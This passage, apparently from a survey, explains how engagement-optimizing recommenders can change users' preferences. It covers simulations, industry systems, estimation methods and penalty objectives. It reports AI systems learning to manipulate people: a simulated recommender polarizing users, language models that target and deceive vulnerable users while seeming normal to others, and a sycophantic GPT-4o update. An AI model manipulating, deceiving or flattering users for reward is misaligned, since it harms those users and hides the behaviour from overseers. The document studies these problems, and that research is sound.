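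Neither example so far meets the conditions exactly. Bob returns to his natural state whenever the AI does nothing, and the news reader passes through six levels of taste for outrage. The conclusion still holds for both, because the AI can keep exposing Bob and the reader's acquired taste never fades. It fails for users who follow the adaptation rule described earlier, in which feelings return toward a baseline. For them, an outrage visit never becomes worth more than 5, so reporting is the better choice at every horizon.

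The important condition is therefore that a changed user would engage more in the long run than the same user could if left unchanged. Carroll and colleagues assume this for the theorem and do not try to show it for any real population. The theorem also does not give a number of steps or imply that a learning algorithm would find the optimal policy.

### Clickbait, where a longer horizon helps

Planning ahead can also remove a harmful incentive. Clickbait gets more immediate engagement, but it disillusions users with the recommendations, so they engage less later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clickbait visit is worth 8 to the news app and a reporting visit 6, but that clickbait reduces the value of every later visit to 3. A myopic policy shows clickbait first. A policy that plans for two visits can get at most 11 (8 + 3) by starting with clickbait and 14 (6 + 8) by starting with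 reporting, so it starts with reporting.

The 14 comes from showing clickbait on the second visit, when there are no later visits for it to affect. An agent that knows when its episode ends has this incentive on the last step, as Carroll and colleagues find in their version of the example. An agent that always plans two visits ahead, with no fixed end, keeps showing reporting.

Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 source, report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its tests succeeded. But they warn that fixing one kind of influence this way may cause another. A longer horizon makes the agent account for later losses, but it also gives the agent time to carry out influence that takes many steps and to collect the resulting reward. A recommender that stopped showing clickbait for this reason might learn to make people compulsive users because doing so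 increases its reward. Lengthening the horizon can also first create an incentive for influence and then remove it. In an example they constructed, influence starts with a loss and then yields a reward that falls by 1 each step, and it is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

### Incentives that exist and incentives that a system learns

A policy can be optimal even if no training process ever finds it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines this gap with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, features of the world and rewards.

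In the simplest diagram of a recommender, a recommendation affects the next state, which records recent clicks, and the state determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans show that this leaves something out. Imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender's state is identical for both, yet an article on national politics will do better with the first student. Some hidden variable must affect the response, so they add one for the user's interests and opinions. Recommendations can affect this variable too, which creates a new path through the graph:

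recommendation → user's later interests → later clicks → later reward

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the variable lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards, so that the decision can change the expected reward through that variable. The new path creates such an incentive on the user's interests. The graph shows only that influence is possible, not whether any particular change in interests would increase the reward.

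A recommender engages in user tampering when it influences a user's preferences or opinions to increase its long-term reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from an agent tampering with its own reward function. They call user tampering learnable if the agent can change the user's interests in some way that would raise its expected reward. An algorithm exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

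Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already drawn a finer distinction:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Present | The behavior would improve the learner's score |
| Revealed | The learner would pick the behavior up, given enough capacity and training |
| Pursued | The learner actually behaves this way |

They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. Kasirzadeh and Evans's term "learnable" is closer to "present" than to "revealed," because a myopic learner may never pick up a behavior that is rewarded only later. The absence of the behavior doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden, since the learner may have had too little data or the task may have been too hard.

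### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender can cause it by changing its users' interests or by changing who uses it. For example, if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the remaining readers may be easier to predict even though nobody's taste has changed.

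Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether a learner that is supposed to ignore such effects really does. They built two very simple tests, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
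| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, so frequent cooperation reveals an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. So the learner can accept a small error now to make its next prediction easier.

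Under ordinary training, almost no learner failed either test. Adding population-based training made failures common when the population was large. This method runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate results, but learners that happened to cooperate scored better when compared, so this outer loop of selection copied them. Shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to select, also made failure more likely.

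Some failures occurred even when selection followed every single step. An investment then has no time to pay off, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago and is therefore collecting a better reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the *Q* values described above, had a similar problem even without an outer loop. With the discount factor γ set to 0, it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, so that setting evidently doesn't guarantee myopic behavior.

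They also built a toy news recommender. Whenever it puts an article in the top position, the user's interest in that topic rises, and users who don't care for the top article become less likely to return. They trained groups of 20 small neural networks with and without the outer loop. With it, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the user base typically consisted of a single type of user. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more shift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was lower, so only the better recommenders seem to have exploited the incentive. Context swapping, a remedy that rotates learners through different copies of the environment, largely worked in the unit tests but did not work well in the recommender.

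Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into this environment. They found that adding an outer loop can increase the shift without changing what the designers measure. This helps explain Russell's endnote about supervised learning, because A/B testing is also an outer loop. Suppose a company shows one group of readers only reporting and another only outrage. If the test ends after four visits, reporting leads by 24 to 22 and the company keeps it. If the test ends after ten, outrage leads by 75 to 60. The length of the test acts as a planning horizon, even though neither version of the app plans ahead.

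A company's A/B tests select far more weakly than population-based training, since they compare a few versions over several weeks. But each group of users usually keeps the same version throughout a test, so if a version makes its users more engaged, its results include that increase.

### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested user tampering in a simulation with explicit planning. An agent makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999. It can see how many items from each source it has recommended and how many the user clicked on, but not the user's opinions.

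Training used five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds of item. Centrists click on centrist items 40% of the time and on each of the other kinds 20% of the time. The environment also simulates polarization. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing item, that user's chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Right-wing users polarize in the same way when they get left-wing items, and centrists' click chances don't change.

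The agent can get more clicks by exploiting this effect. Suppose the factor is always 1.2 (an invented figure) and the agent already knows that the user is strongly left-wing. Showing 30 left-wing items gets 12 clicks on average. Showing four right-wing items first gets only 0.4 clicks from those four, but raises the chance of a click on each left-wing item to the 75% limit. The remaining 26 items, all left-wing, then get 19.5 clicks on average, for a total of 19.9.

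The agent learned a policy of this kind. With left-wing users, it tested their responses to left-wing and centrist items for roughly the first quarter of the episode. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users had become more partisan, and it showed them mainly left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists roughly what they already liked. The pattern recurred across training runs and with kinds of users the agent had not encountered before.

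Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned rewards similar to the trained recommender's. They find this worrying because training produced the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one does about as well. But the baseline can also polarize users. About a third of its random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, and with the factor of 1.2, three of those would raise the chance of a click from 40% to 69%. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much reward a recommender would lose by not polarizing anyone.

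As in the toy news recommender, the researchers built in the possibility of influence themselves. They based it on the "backfire effect", a finding that people can become more extreme after seeing opposing views. Their main source is *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, an experiment in which Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but not by a statistically significant amount.

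Later work gives little reason to expect such a response in general. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy had Facebook users follow news outlets from the opposing political side. Their political opinions did not change detectably, and they became somewhat less hostile to the opposing party. Partisan posts and news articles may well have different effects, so these results don't refute the earlier finding among Republicans, but they make the backfire effect a poor basis for predicting what a real recommender would learn.

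The assumption also determines whether tampering is visible. If people simply came to like whatever they saw, as under mere exposure, an agent that planned ahead would show left-wing users left-wing items from the start, just as a myopic agent would. It would make its users more partisan without recommending anything unusual, and by the definition above it wouldn't count as exploiting user tampering. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can learn to give up immediate reward to change users' opinions when doing so brings more reward later, but it can't show that such opportunities exist on real platforms.

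### Long-term objectives on real platforms

Whether this applies in practice depends partly on whether companies train recommenders to plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans overstate the case when they describe the designs they analyze as commercially dominant. In 2019, YouTube's recommender was still myopic. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems (2019)* describes a live experiment there that replaced the score for immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement.

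YouTube later put a planning system into regular use. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a model trained by reinforcement learning to maximize users' cumulative satisfaction, as YouTube measures it. The company launched it on the page where people watch videos and then on the home page and Shorts. For each candidate video, the model estimates the probability *p* that a user who looks at it will click, the probability *q* that the user will abandon the whole list, and the lift *L*. The lift is the difference between the total future reward if the user clicks and the total if the user abandons the list. For a single objective, the best ranking puts videos in order of

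*p*/(*p* + *q*) × *L*

Suppose one video has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of abandonment and a lift of 2, for a score of 1.6. A second video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of abandonment and a lift of 4, for a score of 2. The second video ranks higher because of what tends to follow a click, even though users are half as likely to click on it.

The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the previous system, and a better model of how people click added 0.66%. These gains include everything that follows a click, and the formula doesn't distinguish between a video that led straight to other good videos and one that gave the viewer a new taste. But the model trains on only the last few days of viewing, so it can't learn about effects that take months, although a heavy user can watch many videos in a few days.

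Other companies have tested planning over different periods. *RecoMind (2025)* reports a live test of reinforcement learning against a policy that maximized the immediate reward. Planning within a single session raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Kuaishou has planned much further ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems (2025)* describes a model of the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on over 20 million users of a live-stream feed, where viewers give paid gifts to streamers, the model raised total revenue by 38.64%. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021%.

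The paper on Kuaishou attributes the gains to stronger relationships between viewers and creators. If that is right, the policy worked partly by making viewers more attached to particular creators. But the experiment recorded spending and viewing, which could also have risen because the policy was better at matching viewers with creators they would have liked anyway.

Most deployed rankers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, including those of Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, did not learn to plan in this way. They used weighted formulas like LinkedIn's, and engineers searched for the weights that gave the best results, which is another outer loop. If engineers judge the weights by how often people return, the search pushes the ranking toward a long-term goal, even though each prediction in the formula is about the next click.

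In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest explain that they avoid direct long-horizon training because return visits are rare, delayed and seldom traceable to a particular recommendation. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of data and a reward designed for each part of the product. They instead looked for early signs that an occasional user was about to become a regular one. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth were good signs, but skimming many subjects was not, after they adjusted for how much a person had seen. They then trained the ranker to predict the promising behavior and gave those predictions weight in the score.

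The gains were mostly a few tenths of a percent. On the home feed, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. *Save, Revisit, Retain (2025)* describes an earlier Pinterest test, with about 12 million users in each group, of a recommender trained on whether people came back to an item. Over two months, this training raised repeat clicks by 0.95% to 1.42%.

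One of Pinterest's trials also shows how a short test can mislead. Engineers penalized items that people opened and closed within a second, and overall results on the home feed improved. But longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less regular users. The engineers then shortened the time limit for those users, and the trends were positive for both regular and less regular users.

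Another of their rewards is openly meant to widen what people use Pinterest for. It doubles the training weight of items a user engaged with that resemble none of the user's established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more uses of the site rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues present this as good for users and for retention, and it may be both. It is also a deliberate effort to change behavior because the change is expected to bring people back. They did not test whether users acquired new tastes or learned that Pinterest catered to tastes they already had.

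Companies therefore optimize for long-term outcomes, and at YouTube the ranker itself plans ahead. None of these studies measured preferences, so they can't show how much of any gain came from changing users. Most of the gains were small, but an average gain of 0.2% could come from a slight improvement for everyone or from a large change in a few people.

### Language models trained on user feedback

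A similar incentive arises when developers train chatbots to please their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved normally with most others, which made the problem hard to detect. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. As in the recommender simulations, the researchers had built the vulnerability into the users. A case involving real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them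 too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that small A/B tests had suggested people liked the update. This case is better evidence that systems learn to exploit feedback than that they learn to change preferences, because flattery can win approval without changing what anyone wants.

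## Estimating the change a recommender would cause

In the simulations described so far, the researchers decided in advance how users' preferences would respond to recommendations. A company considering a new recommender doesn't know how they will respond. It has to use logs of what its earlier recommenders showed people, and what those people chose, to predict how their preferences would change under a policy it has never used. An A/B test would provide some evidence, but it would expose people to the change the company wants to assess.

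Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences. Their method learns from logs of past interactions how preferences change, though it assumes a formula for how people choose.

### From logged choices to predicted preferences

At each step, the recommender shows a slate *s*ₜ, which is the set of items on offer, and the user picks one item, *x*ₜ. The user's preferences are the list of numbers *u*ₜ introduced earlier, and the choice model is again the conditional logit. In the experiments a slate is a mix of kinds of content, so the formula also takes account of how common each kind is:

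P(*x*ₜ = *x*) ∝ *s*ₜ(*x*) · *e*^(β*x*ᵀ*u*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ(*x*) is the share of the slate that *x* makes up, and ∝ means "is proportional to."

A user's later behavior depends on a hidden internal state, *z*ₜ, which contains the user's preferences and anything else that affects that behavior, such as expectations about what the feed will show. The next state depends on the current one and on the slate, *s*ₜ, according to some rule P(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *s*ₜ). Someone who knew this rule could calculate the best possible estimate of a user's preferences from the user's history and work out how those preferences would develop under any policy.

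Nobody knows the rule for real people, so Carroll and colleagues train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to approximate the calculation. The network reads all the slates and choices so far and produces a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible *u*ₜ₊₁. The choice model then converts this belief into a prediction of the next choice:

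P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | history, *s*ₜ₊₁) = Σ P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *u*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₁) · P(*u*ₜ₊₁ | history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The network can learn about preferences only through the choices they lead to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the news app's network assigns a 70% chance that a reader still values outrage at 4 and a 30% chance that the reader has come to value it at 7, with reporting at 6 either way. If β is 1 and the slate is evenly mixed, the reader would choose outrage 12% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. The network therefore predicts that the reader will choose outrage with probability 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73%, or about 30%. If readers with similar histories chose outrage half the time, training would raise the probability the network assigns to the value of 7.

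To find out what a new policy would do, a program simulates it:

1. The network reads a real user's history and produces a belief about the user's next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to the first step.

Averaging the beliefs over many such runs gives the predicted preferences at each future step. A variant of the method estimates what a user's preferences would be if the platform had used a different policy from the beginning. A forecast that starts from today would miss any changes the existing policy has already caused. One network estimates the user's initial preferences from later choices, and another simulates forward from there.

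### The test on simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly to check an estimate, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item is worth 1 to a user whose preferences point the same way and −1 to one whose preferences point the opposite way. Users' preferences start near 130°. The consistency of their choices, β, is highest near 270°, where it reaches 4, and has a smaller peak of 1 near 80°, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving users' preferences to 270°. Preferences drift toward whatever would suit the feed the user expects, under a rule adapted from economics.

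The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking the results. In half of the 10,000, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all kinds 80% of the time.

On trajectories held out for testing, the network predicted preferences about as well as exact inference, which uses the true rule for how users change. It also closely reproduced the average drift of 1,000 users under a recommender that always shows an even mix. This was an easy case because many users in the logs had experienced a policy close to that one, though none had experienced it exactly. The network was somewhat less accurate at estimating how users would have developed if a different policy had been used from the beginning.

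Carroll and colleagues then tested the method with incorrect values of β in its choice model. The predicted preferences were still close to those from exact inference, though less so as the errors in β grew. The network also predicted choices less accurately when the choice model was wrong. A company can observe choices, so it could compare candidate choice models by how accurately the network predicts choices with each one.

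This check can't catch every error. As with the careless and careful choosers described earlier, two formulas with different values of β can predict the same clicks but give estimates of how far a preference has moved that differ by a factor of two. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs can also lead to the same prediction. For example, a network might assign all its probability to the reader liking reporting and outrage equally, or split it evenly between a strong preference for reporting and a strong preference for outrage. Either way, the predicted chance of outrage on the next visit is 50%. Restricting the form of these beliefs was enough to avoid the problem in the simulation, where the researchers had designed the space of preferences themselves.

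One could also try to learn the choice formula, as *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) does. That paper also tests how much showing some items more than others distorts the preferences that choice models infer. But Carroll and colleagues argue that using the same clicks to learn both the formula and how preferences change would require other strong assumptions, such as knowing how many numbers describe a user's internal state.

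### Errors in favor of the worst policies

The network was less accurate at estimating the effects of a policy that plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recommender directly on the simulated users, with the goal of maximizing their total engagement. They then compared the network's estimates with the true values.

| How the chosen items are valued | True total | Estimated total |
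|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| By the user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| By the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 |

Users got nothing of value from this recommender when judged by their initial preferences, but the network estimated a modest benefit. The difference between the first two rows measures how far the policy moved users from their initial preferences. The true difference is 7.57 and the estimated one is 4.30, so the network detected only 57% of the shift. It detected 41% when the shift is measured against random recommendations instead.

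Another recommender, trained to maximize engagement from the network's own simulated people, did even worse. Its three true totals add up to 3.36, but the network estimated 7.17. The true sum for the recommender in the table was 6.33. The estimates did put both recommenders far below two others that Carroll and colleagues had trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, which scored about 15 or 16 on the same sum. The estimates reversed the order of the two penalized recommenders, but their scores were close.

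The method could therefore tell good policies from bad ones in this simulation, which may be enough for a company choosing between candidates. But a company that set a limit on how much a recommender may change people could easily approve one that exceeded it. The error probably arises because a recommender that plans ahead shows sequences of slates that are rare in the logs, so the network predicts that users will respond as they usually did. Carroll and colleagues warn that accuracy can suffer when a new policy differs greatly from the old ones. If so, the method will tend to be least reliable for the unusual policies that most need checking.

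### Several explanations for the same clicks

With real people, it is also hard to tell why choices changed. Suppose a reader of the news app chose outrage 12% of the time in January and 50% of the time in June, both times from slates that the log records as evenly mixed. If β is 1, the reader valued outrage 2 points less than the other kind of content in January and valued the two equally in June. At least four things could explain the change in choices.

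| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | The reader came to value outrage at 6 instead of 4 | The change lasts after a break and isn't due to new information |
| Better knowledge | The reader would always have valued these clips at 6 but expected them to be worth 4 | Surveys of what the reader expects before watching |
| Satiation | The reader is tired of reporting, which is worth 4 for now | Interest in reporting returns after a break |
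| Changed menu | The clips improved, or the reader saw items that the log doesn't include | A complete record of what was on offer |

Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If the reader is tired of reporting, a week away from it might reverse the change, while a new taste for outrage could last for years. A network that predicts tomorrow's click correctly may still be wrong about which is happening, and so about what a new recommender would do.

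Recommendations could plausibly change what users choose by improving their knowledge of the options. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reported a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films. For each user, the researchers divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. They recommended films from the first group and surveyed users about them, surveyed users about films from the second without recommending them, and kept the third as a control. The survey made users consider the films it asked about. Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Asking about a film raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the rate by 1.8 points.

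When users were very uncertain about a film, a recommendation also reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. Watching a film taught them about similar films too. Someone who watches one Korean thriller and then five more may therefore have learned that they like Korean thrillers, without any change in taste. This would look the same in a log as the mere exposure effect.

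The recorded menu can also be wrong. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared stated preferences, recommendations and clicks in six months of logs from a news app. When the app logged a list of recommendations for the day, only 11.29% of the articles people clicked were in it, compared with 9.13% expected by chance. Many clicks came through headlines, category tabs and other parts of the app. A model that treated the logged list as the menu would use the wrong set of options for most of these choices. The app also asked users which topics they preferred, but it stored only the current answer, so Park could not tell when anyone's answer had changed.

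Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that more data of the same kind can't always solve such problems. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but a biased user sometimes mistakes a failure for a success. If an option succeeds half the time and the user takes 40% of its failures for successes, the user sees a success rate of 70%. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user made them, however long the record is.

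An observer who can intervene may do better. If the bias is confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, the observer can make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will probably keep choosing it. The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes. The theorem is about bias rather than changing preferences, and a recommender's log contains more than choices, but in both cases different hidden causes can produce the same behavior. Sometimes only a deliberate change in what people experience can tell those causes apart.

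### Do heavy users learn to like the algorithm?

Surveys that question each person only once don't avoid the problem. *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), an article by the polling company YouGov, reported that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news article, took the poll to suggest that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

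That may be true, but people who already liked algorithmic feeds might spend more time on them, which would produce the same poll results even if nobody's preferences had changed. Heavy users may also get better recommendations because the platform has more data about them.

Age probably accounts for some of the difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. Heavy users are younger than average, and according to YouGov, 29% of them belong to Generation Z. But if that 29% had the preferences of the under-30s and the rest had those of older adults, only about 26% of heavy users would favor algorithmic feeds, well below 44%. This calculation is rough because it combines separate polls and treats everyone over 30 alike. It suggests that age explains only part of the difference, but it doesn't show whether the rest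 comes from selection or from changed preferences.

Comparing polls over time doesn't settle the question either. The figure for adults under 30 rose from 38% in March 2023 to 51%, but by then the age group included some different people, and the feeds had changed too.

### Recent attempts with real data

The closest counterpart to the method on a real platform is a model of viewing at Netflix, which *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted to two million users and about 7,000 titles. The model represents each person's current preferences as a summary of their viewing history, adds a bonus to the value of any title that Netflix recommends, and predicts what the person will watch. In simulations of other recommenders, random recommendations reduced engagement by 16%, recommending whatever is popular reduced it by 12%, and a method Netflix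 used a decade ago reduced it by 4%.

Zielnicki and colleagues also checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed people more or fewer titles from particular categories. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what happened. This is better evidence than a simulation can provide, but it concerns how people substitute one title for another, not how their tastes develop. If someone who watched crime dramas last month watches more this month, the first ones may have created a taste, or the person may always have liked them. Economists have worked on separating these two explanations for decades, but Zielnicki and colleagues write that they were more interested in modeling how preferences evolve than in separating the two explanations.

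Some papers describe changes in behavior as changes in preference. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures "preference drift" in Amazon reviews by combining changes in the categories people buy from, changes in their average ratings, and the share of items they had not bought before. New parents who start buying diapers would score high on the first measure, and people who buy each book only once would score high on the last. The score may help predict purchases, but it can't show whether a recommender changed anyone's tastes.

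Simulated people can't reliably show how a recommender would change real people's preferences. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 agents built on language models browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. After about 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher than before. However, the language models were probably trained on text about the mere exposure effect, so the agents may have been reproducing a known finding.

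An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms came closer to separating changes in the recommender from changes in its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a week in 2022 when the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the software ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

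To find out why, Luo and colleagues split the share of viewing that went to each category of video into two parts:

played = recommended × conversion rate

After the campaign, the platform recommended more videos from categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, which indicates that the recommender had learned something. The conversion rate, the fraction of recommended videos that people played, also rose in nearly every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching of videos to users within each category, but they can't rule out that the campaign made people more attached to the platform. The split identifies what the recommender did differently but can't fully identify what changed in the users, because people play more of what they see both when the selection improves and when their tastes move toward it.

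### Data that would identify a change in preference

A better test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months and then give everyone the same slates. Suppose that after six months, readers whose feed was full of outrage choose outrage 50% of the time from evenly mixed slates, while readers whose feed was full of reporting choose it 12% of the time. Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation for the gap, and the identical slates rule out differences in the menu. If β is 1 for both groups, the gap corresponds to 2 points of value.

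Some of the 2 points could still be due to knowledge or satiation. Researchers could tell the second group what the clips are like and test it again. If its share of outrage rose to 30%, better knowledge would account for about 1.15 of the 2 points. They could then repeat the comparison after both groups had spent a few weeks away from the app, to see how much of the rest was satiation. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) shows how a working site can collect data on users' knowledge by recording what they expect of films they haven't seen. These data can distinguish someone who avoids a film because they know they dislike that kind from someone who is unsure about it.

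Companies already run part of this test. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment in which Netflix kept a control group on an old version of its recommender while other users received a series of improvements. This experiment, like some that researchers have run on political feeds, provides the random assignment and the long period of different exposure. To measure a lasting change in preferences, Netflix would also have to show both groups the same selection of titles for a while. Random selections would be the most informative. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that they would reduce engagement by about 16% while they lasted, but the company could limit the loss by including only a small sample of users for a few days.

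## Penalties and objectives meant to prevent unwanted change

A company that could estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences would still have to decide which changes to prevent. Engagement is a poor guide because it doesn't measure whether the change itself is good or bad. Specifying what people ought to want is hard, and few users would want a platform to try. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit such changes without specifying the right preferences.

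### Safe shifts and penalized training

Carroll and colleagues ask the designer to choose some trusted paths of preference change, which they call safe shifts. These don't have to include every acceptable change. If a recommender would take users far from the safe shifts, the company should investigate before releasing it.

They measure how far by valuing the same choices twice. Let *x*ₜ be the item a user chooses at step *t* under the new recommender, *u*ₜ the user's preferences at that step, and *v*ₜ the preferences the user would have had on the safe path. The distance between the two paths is

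*D* = Σ (*x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ − *x*ₜᵀ*v*ₜ)

averaged over the choices the user might make. In the news example, ten outrage visits are worth 75 by the reader's values at the time and 40 by the reader's original values, so their distance from the original values is 35. For ten reporting visits it is zero.

Unlike an ordinary distance, *D* counts only the items the user chooses, so a recommender that never showed gardening posts could let an interest in gardening die out without adding anything to *D*. *D* can also be negative, if the chosen items would have been worth more to the user on the safe path.

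Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, held constant, which they call very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other is how preferences would develop in a user who knew about everything on the platform and could choose freely among it. Since nobody can collect data on such a user, they substitute the preferences a user would develop under a recommender that picks at random, so that the feed has the same mix of content as the catalog. They call these changes natural preference shifts.

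The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of each distance from total engagement. Because both distances include engagement, the result simplifies to a weighted sum:

engagement + ν₁ × (value by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value by random-feed preferences)

In their experiments, for example, Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight by subtracting a third of each distance. They used the simulated users described earlier to train recommenders with and without the penalty.

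| How the chosen items are valued | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

With long-horizon training, the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. Plots of users' preferences are more independent evidence. Preferences stayed closer to both baselines under the penalized recommender, while the unpenalized one drove them into a single region. Comparing the two unpenalized recommenders is also a fair test of the sum as a metric, since neither was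 trained on it. The long-horizon one had higher engagement but a lower sum, and it shifted users' preferences further.

Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, and companies compete over tenths of a percent. The loss on a real platform could be much smaller, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would raise engagement substantially. The penalty doesn't always reduce engagement. The myopic recommender gained some, although the researchers call its behavior under the penalty somewhat arbitrary.

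The last column of the table also contains a negative distance. The items users chose were worth 5.28 to them at the time but would have been worth 6.21 by their initial preferences. The objective rewards a recommender for satisfying users' initial preferences even after those preferences have changed.

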